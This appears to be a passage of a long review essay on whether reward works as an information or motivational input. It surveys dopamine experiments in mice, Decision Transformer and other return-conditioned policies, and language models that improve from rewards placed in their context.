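In the 2018 model's last simulation, a dopamine signal was the network's only source of information about reward. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues tested whether dopamine serves as a source of this information in mice that could also hear and taste the outcome. A mouse first poked its nose into a left or right port, which opened either an upper or a lower port. The left port, for example, would open the upper one 80 per cent of the time. In most blocks of trials, either the upper or the lower port gave water with probability 0.8, and the other with probability 0.2. A sound signalled the result just before any water arrived.

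Suppose the mouse doesn't know whether the upper or lower port is better. Getting water at the upper port should raise the probability it assigns to "upper is better" from 0.5 to 0.8, and getting none there should lower it to 0.2. If dopamine carries this information, a burst of dopamine after the mouse gets no water at the upper port should raise the probability again. The mouse should then prefer the left port, since that usually leads to the upper one. If it had reached the upper port by the rare route from the right, the burst should make it switch to the left.

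On a quarter of trials, the researchers used light to stimulate VTA dopamine neurons in seven mice as the outcome sound began. The mice's next choices did not show this pattern, and the mice did not just repeat their previous choice. The researchers calculated that the data were about 21 times more likely if stimulation had no effect than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons in seven other mice also left the next choice unchanged, and the corresponding ratio was about 16.

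The light did affect the mice's behaviour. The first group would work for stimulation alone, and in a separate test, inhibition made the second group less likely to repeat an action. Even in the two-step task, stimulation a fifth of a second after the first choice made mice slightly more likely to repeat that choice.

Stimulation at the outcome also made the mice start their next trial sooner. This looks more like an effect of motivation than of information, since it changed when the mice acted but not what they chose. Dopamine activity was also higher throughout a trial when rewards had recently been plentiful, which broadly fits what Niv and colleagues had proposed for background dopamine.

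Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a different model to explain the results. A recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex. It receives ordinary observations, including the outcome, and learns to predict the next observation. A second, memoryless network represents the basal ganglia, a group of regions that includes the striatum. It takes the first network's activity as input and uses prediction errors to learn which action to take. The design resembles Kuo and colleagues' agent, which also learned to predict separately from learning to act.

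The model still changed its choices after rewards when all its weights were frozen, because each outcome altered the recurrent network's activity. To simulate stimulation, the researchers let a positive prediction error change the weights of the basal ganglia network. Stimulation just after the first choice made the model more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulation at the outcome strengthened the habit of poking the upper port when it was lit, which doesn't affect the next choice between left and right. The researchers conclude that rewards guided the mice's choices through "the information they provide about the state of the world", and that this information did not depend on dopamine.

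Wang and colleagues had allowed for this situation when they suggested that a signal such as the taste of juice might replace dopamine as an input. The mice seem to have relied on such a signal when it was available. Some doubt remains because the researchers measured dopamine in the VTA and striatum but not in the prefrontal cortex, so they could not say how closely their stimulation reproduced whatever change in prefrontal dopamine a real reward would cause.

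### Why stimulation changes choices in other experiments

Changing dopamine at the outcome did alter later choices in Berke's laboratory and in Stopper and colleagues' lever task. One likely reason is that those rats made a single choice and then learned the result, so their choice was the latest action for dopamine to strengthen. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' mice poked another port between their first choice and the outcome, which came at least 1.4 seconds after that choice.

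Dopamine may also work through cues. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, trained mice to turn a wheel left or right, with dopamine stimulation as the only reward. One direction produced a tone 70 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. After the tone, the mouse could lick a dry spout to receive one second of stimulation. The mice learned to switch when the better direction changed, so they appeared to be choosing in order to get dopamine.

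Sometimes, however, a mouse heard the tone but did not lick to collect the stimulation. On average, its next choice was the same as when it had collected the stimulation, and it was no slower to start the next trial. The comparison is imperfect because the mice chose when to skip the stimulation. In a second experiment, which avoided this problem, the researchers gave another group of mice the stimulation immediately after the choice, with or without the tone. Performance fell sharply without the tone. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues argue that dopamine had made the tone valuable and that the mice were now working for the tone.

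The same explanation could apply to an experiment on two monkeys, *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016). The monkeys chose between two new pictures that led to the same reward, but one picture also led to stimulation of dopamine neurons. They began to prefer that picture after about ten trials. The stimulation could have gradually increased the picture's value even if dopamine did not signal each outcome to the prefrontal cortex.

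Practice may also matter. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' mice had trained for four to six weeks and knew that the better port would change. The mice in *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning* (2025) had learned over ten days to turn left for food. When the researchers reversed the task for the first time, inhibiting dopamine neurons weakened the mice's switch to the right. An animal that has never met a reversal has not trained a fast learner to handle it, so it may have to rely on slower changes that need dopamine. But this experiment also inhibited a different group of dopamine neurons, and did so while the mice were turning, so practice is only one possible explanation.

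### Which parts of the theory hold up

There is now good evidence for the two timescales of learning. Hattori and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used different tasks and studied different brain areas, and both found that blocking plasticity slowed early learning but left expert animals unaffected. The evidence that fast learning happens through neural activity is nearly as strong, particularly because the experts' memories faded within minutes. Settling the question would require blocking plasticity in the striatum and the cortex at once and testing whether an expert could still follow a reversal.

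There is much less evidence that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex. None of these experiments disrupted prefrontal dopamine over the weeks in which an animal learns how a task works. There is better evidence that dopamine affects slow learning elsewhere in the brain. Coddington (2023) reports that the size of a mouse's first dopamine responses predicted how well it had learned hundreds of trials later, which is what we would expect if dopamine sets the learning rate. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) models dopamine in part of the striatum as a teaching signal for particular connections from the cortex. Both results would fit the older theory equally well.

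The experiments give the least support to the idea that dopamine also informs the prefrontal network about each reward. In the only experiment here that tested this against a real outcome, the mice based their choices on the outcome and ignored the dopamine. Dopamine could still inform the network in tasks where the outcome is harder to perceive. Dopamine did immediately affect how soon the mice started again, an effect the 2018 model leaves out.

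Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model also offers a rival account of the slow training, in which the cortex learns by predicting what will happen next and dopamine trains only the basal ganglia. The two accounts differ on what would happen if a mouse learned the two-step task with its prefrontal dopamine blocked. Prefrontal activity should never come to track which port is better if dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, but should do so as usual if the cortex learns by prediction.

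## Decision Transformer and other policies told what return to aim for

Recurrent meta-RL agents receive reward after they act and use it to choose their next actions. Another family of policies receives a target for total reward, set by the user, before acting. Changing this target can immediately change what the policy does without changing its weights, so the target looks like a better candidate for a motivational channel than a report of past reward. Sam Ringer argues that most trained models never "get" reward, but has remarked that these policies do.

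### Rewards as commands

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed a network that takes a desired return and a time limit and produces an action. Schmidhuber calls these inputs commands, such as "get so much reward within so much time". This reverses the role of a value network, which takes an action and predicts the return.

Each training example pairs what the agent did with the reward it turned out to earn. If an agent earned a total reward of 3 over its last 20 steps, what it did was a correct response to the command "get 3 in 20 steps", even if 3 is a poor score. Every pair of start and end times gives another example, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million. The network then learns from these examples by ordinary supervised learning, in which each input comes with the right answer.

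Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. With few states and plenty of data, the right answer is a matter of counting:

P(action | state, return, time) = matching stretches that began with this action / all matching stretches

A stretch matches if it started in the given state, lasted the given time and produced the given return. The smallest example has two actions in the first state. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives 2 but leads to a second state, where the only action gives −1. If the command is to get 1 in one step, the agent takes the first action. If the command is to get 1 in two steps, it takes the second, because 2 − 1 = 1. The program then subtracts the reward of 2 and the one step used, so the command becomes "get −1 in one step", and the agent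 takes the action that gives −1.

To get better scores, Srivastava and colleagues keep the best episodes so far, train the policy on them, and then ask for a return between the average of those episodes and one standard deviation above that average. Some of the new episodes score higher than the old ones, and the researchers add these to the collection.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reached nearly the same method independently. Their derivation separates two steps that policy-gradient training combines. For any target, the network should imitate the episodes that earned it. All the improvement comes from choosing higher targets, by weighting the frequency of each return Z by e^(Z/β). A larger β makes the shift towards high returns smaller. If returns of 0 and 1 are equally common and β is 1, the target in the next round is 1 about 73 per cent of the time.

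Kumar and colleagues also found it better to multiply the network's internal features by a learned function of the target than to add the target to the inputs, because a network can learn to ignore an input. Their method still performed much worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

### Decision Transformer step by step

Chen, Lu and colleagues popularized the idea in *Decision Transformer* (2021). They used a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It processes a sequence of items called tokens and can draw on all the earlier ones at each point. They trained it on a fixed log of past episodes with no new trial and error, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

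Each step of an episode supplies three tokens, the return-to-go G, the observation s and the action a, so the sequence runs

G₁, s₁, a₁, G₂, s₂, a₂, …

In training, G is the reward the logged episode went on to earn from that step. If an episode paid 0, 2 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3. The network has to predict each logged action from the tokens before it, and training minimises

loss = −Σ ln π(aₜ | Gₜ, sₜ, earlier tokens)

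where π is the probability the network gives to the action. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and logged action.

In REINFORCE, reward multiplies the weight change, so a good episode pushes the policy further than a mediocre one. Decision Transformer and similar policies are trained without this multiplier. An episode that earned 0 teaches the network as much as one that earned 100, because it is a correct example of how to earn 0.

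At runtime there is no logged future to add up, so the user sets the first G. Suppose a user asks for 5, and the episode goes slightly worse than the logged one:

| Step | Return-to-go given to the network | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| After the last step | 1 | none |

The agent has earned 4 and missed its target by 1. The miss has no further effect, because the episode is over and the weights don't change.

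The program around the network subtracts each reward from the return-to-go. But the transformer receives its earlier returns-to-go as input, so a drop from 5 to 4 shows that the reward was 1. The same tokens therefore carry both a target and a record of past rewards. Other transformers use such a record to learn new tasks in context.

### Results on games and simulated robots

Chen and colleagues compared their model mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns values from a log and lowers its value estimates for actions the log rarely contains, and with behaviour cloning, which imitates the whole log without a target return. On four Atari games, they trained on 1 per cent of an earlier game-playing agent's experience. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 a professional player.

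| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

On nine tests with simulated walking and running robots, where 100 means expert performance, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and cloning 46.4. Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's scores from its original publication. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran CQL on corrected versions of the logs, and it averaged about 81 on the same nine tests, above Decision Transformer's 74.7.

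Decision Transformer succeeded more clearly on a task with a long delay before the reward. The agent passes through three rooms, and opening the door in the last one earns a reward only if the agent picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, Decision Transformer solved the task 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent. CQL has to pass value back step by step from the door to the key, whereas the return-to-go identifies successful episodes from their first step. Cloning only the successful episodes worked just as well, at 95.1 per cent.

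Chen and colleagues also withheld all reward until the final step in three tests with a one-legged hopping robot. On one test, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's hardly changed (107.6 to 107.3). Decision Transformer lost a few points on the other two. With reward withheld, the return-to-go stays at the user's target for the whole episode, so it gives no information about how the agent is doing. On this robot, then, the input's usefulness came almost entirely from the target rather than the record of reward.

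### Which ingredient matters

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a plain network with two hidden layers. It received the current observation and the average reward wanted from then on, but no history. On twelve robot tests it averaged 54.7, against 57.0 for Decision Transformer and 63.0 for CQL. The size of the network and the precautions against overfitting mattered more than the type of network. They did not test Atari, where history seems to help. When Chen and colleagues cut Decision Transformer's context to a single step, its Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5.

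Whether the network was told to aim for a return or a goal mattered far more. In some tests a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, and in others a robot arm had to complete several kitchen tasks. Emmons and colleagues trained one version of their network to aim for a given return and another to aim for a given goal, such as a location in the maze.

| Test | Told a return | Told a goal |
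|---|---|---|
| Mazes (average of six) | 25.6 | 53.5 |
| Kitchen tasks (average of three) | 1.0 | 54.0 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the designer has to know what earns the reward to give the network a goal. But it suggests that a target return is a poor way to tell a policy what to do. An instruction to go to the far corner narrows the choice of action at every junction, while an instruction to earn a return of 1 doesn't specify where the reward is.

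In other settings, the target hardly matters. *RvS* also tested a method that clones only the best tenth of the log, and it averaged 56.2 on the robot tests, about the same as Decision Transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) used a simulated shop that prices perishable stock. Cloning the whole log there earned 96.8 per cent of the best possible return, against 97.0 for the *RvS* network and 96.3 for Decision Transformer. The pricing rule that had produced the log was already sensible, so there was little to gain from setting a higher target. The target mattered more on Breakout, where data was scarce. Cloning the best tenth of that log scored only 28.5, so Decision Transformer must have learned a good deal from episodes it did not later imitate closely.

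### Mistaking luck for skill

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe one always pays 5. The risky one pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1. A log records 1,000 tries of each:

| Return | Safe tries | Risky tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 900 |

Every training episode with a return of 10 began with the risky action, so if the user asks for 10, the network takes that action and earns 1 on average. If the user asks for only 5, it takes the safe action and earns 5. If the user asks for 0, it takes the risky action, just as it does for 10.

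More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. The network has correctly learned which action preceded a return of 10, but the user needed to know how often each action leads to that return. According to Rawat, such a policy favours actions whose best returns are high over actions whose average return is high.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, given unlimited data, a policy of this kind can consistently achieve a target only if knowing the target gives no extra information about how the environment will respond to the policy's actions. In the example, a target of 5 meets this condition, but a target of 10 does not, because it implies that the gamble will succeed.

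They tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by building a tile worth 128. Decision Transformer won about 57 per cent of its games and CQL won 70 per cent. Training on all 5 million steps of the log instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve Decision Transformer's results. The problem had not shown up on the standard benchmarks because Atari games and simulated robots involve very little chance.

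Their fix, called ESPER, sorts the logged episodes into groups by what the agent did, while a second network checks that the groups contain no information about luck. It then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the example, every safe episode gets the label 5 and every risky one gets the label 1, even if it won, so asking for the highest available return leads to the safe action. ESPER won 81 per cent of its games of 2048. In Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes failed to guard one column, it could win or lose on request.

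Schmidhuber had already suggested two remedies. One was to train the network on expected rewards instead of actual rewards. The other was to give it the current time step as an extra input, so that "a few lucky past experiences" would not mislead it. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) replaces the return with a learned summary of the future, which should leave out whatever the agent cannot control.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces these failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the user wants to maximise. The wording of the request matters too. Schmidhuber's design allows commands such as "more than this". If the user asks for more than 4, 1,000 safe and 100 risky tries qualify, so the network chooses the safe option 91 per cent of the time and earns about 4.6. Choosing at random would earn 3, and the best policy would earn 5. This fits the 2026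 paper's other finding, that a well-matched criterion always improves on the logged behaviour but can do so too cautiously.

### Joining good parts of different episodes

The other well-known failure can occur without chance. Suppose a log of a small maze contains three kinds of episode. Some start at A and leave at once by a side exit, earning 3. Others go from A to a junction M and turn left, earning nothing. The rest start somewhere else, reach M and turn right, earning 10. The best plan from A is to go to M and turn right, but no logged episode does this.

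A method that learns values finds the plan easily. Turning right at M gives a reward of 10, so M is worth 10, and so is moving from A to M. A return-conditioned policy has only two returns from A in its training data. It takes the exit when the target return is 3, but when the target is 10 it has no example to imitate and has to guess. If it happens to move to M, it can then turn right, because the data includes episodes that earned 10 from M.

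Researchers have tried several repairs. One runs Q-learning on the log first and relabels the returns with the learned values, so that the move from A to M is labelled 10 instead of 0. Others generate intermediate targets, or shorten the history the network receives so that a poor start does not have to lead to a poor finish. Giving the policy a goal can also help, as the maze results suggest. Most of these repairs bring back part of the value learning that Decision Transformer left out. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concluded that the plain method is promising mainly where outcomes are predictable and the logged behaviour is already good.

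### Where the target enters the network

In a Decision Transformer, one token in three is a return-to-go, although each holds only a single number. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes these tokens from the sequence and mixes the target return into the network's features instead, much as Kumar and colleagues had done. This makes the sequence a third shorter. Because a transformer's main computation grows with the square of the sequence length, it falls in theory to four ninths of its original amount.

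The new model, SlimDT, averaged 82.6 on the nine robot tests, against 76.2 for Decision Transformer. On six harder tests, in which a robot hand had to handle a pen, a hammer and a door, SlimDT averaged 53.1 and Decision Transformer 32.2. The 53.1 overstates SlimDT's performance because it uses the best of eight variants for each test. The best single variant averaged 48.3, which is still a large improvement.

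The best place to feed in the target differed between the two sets of tests. For the walking and running robots, the network did best when the transformer processed the observations and actions first and the current target then rescaled the result, so these robots seem to need only the target. For the hand, the network usually did better when it could compare the observations with the whole recent run of returns-to-go. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the hand's rewards change abruptly. A sudden drop in the return-to-go shows that something important has just happened, such as the hand getting hold of the hammer, which the observations may not make obvious.

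### Asking for too little or too much

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and found that the achieved return rose with it in every task. The two matched almost perfectly in Pong and with two of the simulated robots. In Seaquest, the model could achieve a higher return than the best episode in its training data when the target was set that high.

How closely the achieved return matches the requested one depends on what the log contains. Emmons and colleagues used a log of a two-legged walking robot, with episodes from both a mediocre policy and an expert. Requesting a return of 100 produced about 70, while requesting 110 produced about 105. Whatever return they requested, the robot only ever performed at about the level of one of the two policies.

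Requests for low returns can fail for a similar reason. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the best episodes for training, so by the end the network has not been trained on low returns for a long time, and they warn that it may not produce them when asked.

At the other extreme, users often set the target above the highest possible return to draw out the best behaviour. This works up to a point, but a target that is much too high harms performance. Subtracting each reward from the target can also make the target impossible to reach. If the target is 200 and the agent loses 100 in a crash, the return-to-go rises to 300, which may be more than the agent can still earn in that episode. Srivastava and colleagues had this problem in a moon-landing game and capped the target at the highest achievable return.

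In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese examined the internals of a very small, single-layer Decision Transformer. It acted in a grid of squares, where reaching the goal square earned a reward and hitting a moving obstacle brought a penalty. They found several distinct behaviours, each appearing for particular combinations of target return and observation, and traced some of them to individual parts of the network. The model went to the goal square when given a high target and avoided it when given a low one.

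An agent that no longer pursued reward would wander and sometimes reach the goal by accident. Avoiding the goal requires information about where it is. We would expect a network imitating low-return episodes to avoid the goal, since episodes that reach it have high returns. One tiny model is limited evidence, but ESPER's ability to lose at Connect Four when told to aim for a loss supports the same interpretation.

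### Drive, instruction or description

The target return resembles a drive in some respects. Changing it changes behaviour immediately, before any reward arrives and without changing the weights. It can also affect effort. One of the robots that matched its targets closely earns reward mainly by running fast, so a lower target makes it run more slowly. The return-to-go also falls as the agent collects reward, much as hunger falls while a rat eats.

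The comparison with hunger fails when the return-to-go reaches zero, because the agent then avoids further reward, whereas a rat that has eaten its fill may just ignore more food. Suppose the agent from the safe-and-risky example has two tries, and the user asks for 10 in total. Two safe tries would guarantee it. But if the log contains random pairs of tries, about 15 per cent of the pairs that earned 10 began with the risky action, so the agent sometimes begins that way too. If the risky action pays 10, the return-to-go drops to 0. Only risky tries ever paid 0 in the log, so the agent takes the risky action again and gives up a guaranteed 5.

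Effort also rises for a different reason in these agents than in animals. In Niv and colleagues' account, a rat works faster when food is plentiful because it then misses out on more food with each second it wastes. The running robot speeds up when given a higher target because the episodes with higher returns in its log were faster. If the log came from a task where the episodes with the least effort scored highest, a higher target would reduce the agent's effort.

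The training also gives the network no preference for a high return. Its loss treats 10 and 0 as labels for two kinds of episode. Letters would work as well as numbers, except that generalising to new targets would be harder. In RL², the outer loop fixes what the agent aims for, and the reward input only supplies evidence. Here the input selects the aim, but only the user who chose the number wants more reward. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever without anyone setting them a target, because a change in their bodies had changed what salt was worth to them.

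The target is therefore closer to an instruction, and it works like one when the agent can control the outcome. The safe-and-risky case is consistent with this reading, because someone ordered to get exactly 10 in one try would also have to gamble. A better test is to ask for a return that the agent could certainly achieve. Paster and colleagues built such a test with three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 about half the time, but its losses are large enough to bring its average to −2.5. Anyone told to get 1 would choose the first action. A policy trained on random choices takes the gamble a third of the time, because a third of the logged episodes that returned 1 came from gambling, and its average return is −0.17. The walking robot fails a similar test. It could walk well enough to get 105, so it presumably had the skill to get 100 by slowing down a little,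 but when given a target of 100 it walked like the mediocre policy and got 70.

Both failures make sense if the target return describes the episode to imitate. The network continues an episode the way past episodes with that return continued, whether the return came from skill or luck. Users treat the target as an instruction, which is safe when the outcome it describes depends only on what the agent does. ESPER makes the labels work more like instructions by changing them so that each describes an outcome the agent can bring about.

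A drive could still be outside the network, in whatever sets the target reward. Schmidhuber's design has one input for signals such as pain or a low battery and another, called "desire", for the reward the agent should obtain. The first could in principle control the second, so that a robot's target rose as its battery ran down. In his example, though, the user sets the target.

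## Transformers and language models that improve from rewards in their context

A Decision Transformer takes a target return, high or low, as input, but it does not improve from one episode to the next because its context usually covers less than one episode. RL² does improve, because it keeps its hidden state between episodes. A transformer with a longer context can hold the earlier episodes themselves, and some of these transformers improve from their rewards even though they were not trained to obtain reward.

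### Imitating an agent while it learns

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate agents that were still learning. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved every observation, action and reward from the first episode to the last. The transformer then learned to predict each action from a long stretch of the preceding history. The loss is the same as Decision Transformer's, but the inputs are observations, actions and rewards, with no return-to-go. Because the agents in the data improved over time, predicting the next action accurately often means predicting slightly better play than the context contains.

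Reward is only an input here, whereas in RL² it also trains the weights. If the transformer does well on a new task, that is because the agents it imitates learned to do well on theirs.

The simplest test is Dark Room, a 9 by 9 grid with an invisible goal on one square. The agent observes only its own coordinates. It starts each 20-step episode in the centre and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal and 0 otherwise. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved over successive episodes until it did about as well as a fully trained RL² agent. It needed a context of two to four episodes to play near-optimally. A transformer trained on expert episodes alone mostly failed to improve.

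Two further results suggest that imitation also determines how fast the transformer improves. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the training histories, so that the agents in them seemed to improve in bigger jumps, the transformer learned with less experience than the original algorithm needed. They also gave the transformer episodes from partly trained agents as a starting point. It improved on all of them, and it reached near-perfect play sooner when those episodes were better.

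### A simple rule that would solve Dark Room

Dark Room may not require a general learning algorithm. The goal never moves, so a single reward of 1 reveals where it is. A network could succeed with the rule "if an earlier episode contains a reward, go back to where it happened, and otherwise wander". At the start, each of the 81 squares has a 1/81 probability of being the goal. After the agent has visited 20 squares without a reward, the probability for each of the other 61 rises to 1/61. On this view, the network is inferring which of 81 known tasks it faces, as a recurrent agent does with its belief state.

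The same view explains why expert episodes were poor training data. Experts always reach the goal, so their histories contain no examples of what to do after an episode without reward.

Laskin and colleagues' harder tasks only partly answer the objection. In one, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer played almost perfectly even though fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. But it could have used much the same rule to find the key's square and then the door's.

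A more informative test used a bandit with ten arms. The good arms were odd-numbered 95 per cent of the time in training and even-numbered 95 per cent of the time in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the method whose histories it had been trained to imitate, while RL² did not adapt to the change. RL² had presumably learned to favour odd arms because that earned more reward in training. UCB tries every arm whatever its number, and the transformer seems to have learned to do the same. Imitation therefore produced a more general procedure than training for reward, although still only for bandits.

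### Putting scores back into the prompt

Language models might improve from rewards without special training, because their training text contains many accounts of people trying, failing and doing better. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Is Enough* by giving a model the same task repeatedly, sometimes 50 times or more. Each new prompt contained the model's earlier answers, each with a number labelled "Reward". The prompts usually alternated between asking for an answer completely different from the earlier ones and asking for one that would score higher.

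If the answers improve, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may be using the numbers to move towards its better attempts. Seeing the earlier attempts may help by itself, whatever the numbers are. Or the model may be continuing a pattern common in its training data, where later drafts tend to be better than earlier ones.

One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. The model, GPT-4.1, also scored its own steps, giving 3 if it looked certain that 24 could still be reached and 0 if it looked impossible. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, it calculated 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10. It scored these steps 3, 3 and 0, correctly placing the mistake in the last step, since 6 × 4 is 24.

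After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90 per cent of 100 problems at least once, compared with 49 per cent for 50 independent attempts and 47 per cent for Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answer in words. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, its average best score was 88 out of 100, against 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts. A language model acting as judge also preferred its short stories to those from the other methods.

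Song and colleagues found that performance fell when they set every reward to 0, and also when they left rewards out and asked only for different answers. Neither control isolates the effect of the reward values. Scoring a good step 0 gives the model misleading information instead of withholding information, and the version without rewards also lacked the instruction to aim for a higher score. Song and colleagues did not test random or reversed rewards.

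Their best evidence that the reward scores matter comes from a task in which GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended and had to guess their abstracts. The reward was roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. This share reached 0.59 after 200 rounds, whereas the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. Without the scores, the model's earlier guesses contain no information about the real abstract. Some of the gain may have come from longer answers, because the measure does not penalise extra words.

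### False rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran the missing controls in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. Qwen-3.5-9B worked repeatedly on programming problems and ScienceWorld tasks, with up to ten of its earlier attempts in the prompt. These attempts came with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards or flipped rewards, which gave the best attempt the worst score. With true rewards, the model did clearly better than with no earlier attempts. It did about as well with random rewards or no rewards as with true ones, and flipped rewards made it only slightly worse on the programming problems.

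In this frozen-weight test, most of the improvement seems to have come from showing the model the attempts, not from the rewards. The result also counts against the idea that the model was continuing a run of rising scores, because flipping the rewards would have turned a rising run into a falling one.

The earlier programs helped even when they did not make sense. Shuffling their middle lines left the average score on one set of problems at 0.24, but replacing the programs with ones written for other problems halved it to 0.12.

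Kwon and colleagues also gave six models a fixed set of five attempts per problem. The models did better with true rewards than with both random and flipped ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. That count exaggerates the case against reward, because the earlier attempts did not help in 213 combinations, which leaves 14 of the remaining 147. Even if rewards had no effect, true rewards should come first about a third of the time unless ties are common, so ties must have been common and the count is only a rough guide.

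A more sensitive measurement found that the model does respond to reward. The researchers put ten attempts in the prompt and counted how often the model produced an exact structural copy of the worst one or the best one:

| What the prompt contained | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
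| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, but with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change is in the direction expected if the model favoured high rewards. Kwon and colleagues put the effect of reward at about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt, but calculated this from the probability of the worst attempt. For the best attempt, the true reward raised the copying rate by 1.2 percentage points, more than the 0.7 points from showing the attempt without a reward. An attempt's position mattered far more than either. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised its copying rate to 13.2 per cent.

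The two groups' results may both be right. A model can often evaluate a short program by reading it, so a score adds little, but it can evaluate its guess at an unseen abstract only by the score. Kwon and colleagues' models were also small or mid-range, and a larger model might make more use of the scores. For now, an improvement is hard to attribute to the reward unless the experimenter has also tried false rewards.

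### Training language models to learn from failure

Another approach is to train the language model for this purpose, as the outer loop trains RL². In Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, a model called LaMer gets up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt it writes a note on what went wrong and what to try next, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Training also gives each action partial credit for success in later attempts:

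credit = return in this attempt + 0.6 × return in the next + 0.36 × return in the one after

If the first attempt fails and the second earns a reward of 1, the actions in the first still receive a credit of 0.6, so a failed attempt is worth making if it uncovers something useful.

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the best of several methods that train on single attempts. Both started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and used the same number of training episodes. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

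| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, which is consistent with it using the first attempt to explore. It also did better on types of household chores it had not trained on, such as cooling an object and putting it away (81.0 per cent against 58.1 per cent).

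These gains provide little evidence about whether a reward number guides the model. LaMer gets another attempt only if the last one failed, so the presence of an earlier attempt already shows that it failed. But the content of the prompt mattered a good deal. In Sokoban, LaMer solved 34.8 per cent of the puzzles with only a record of its earlier attempts and 56.4 per cent with only its notes. Because it did better without the record, seeing earlier attempts can't fully explain the gains.

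A successor, *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also shows that a model can succeed without receiving reward as a number. Its prompt contains the model's notes and the current situation, with no separate reward input. In that group's tests, the model succeeded on every Webshop task by the final attempt, against 70.3 per cent for LaMer. Reward still shaped the weights, because the training objective rewarded the result of the last attempt, and it may have influenced the notes.

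The strongest test on unfamiliar tasks comes from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained a model on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, blackjack and rock-paper-scissors, with three rounds of each game and a reward equal to the number of rounds won. They then tested it on two games it had not trained on, solving a maze and guessing a hidden sequence in Mastermind. In the third round, the model solved 55 per cent of the mazes, compared with 45 per cent after ordinary training on the same five games and 22 per cent before training. For Mastermind, the figures were 59, 21 and 27 per cent.

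This result goes further than the one in Dark Room, because a rule such as "return to the rewarded square" would not help in Mastermind. The model has learned something more general, perhaps to find out what is hidden and use it in the next round. Still, the games all have a hidden fact to discover, and Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, since both give hints about a hidden sequence after each guess. Those hints contain much more information than a reward of 0 or 1, so the model could have improved without using the reward.

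### Prediction errors inside a language model

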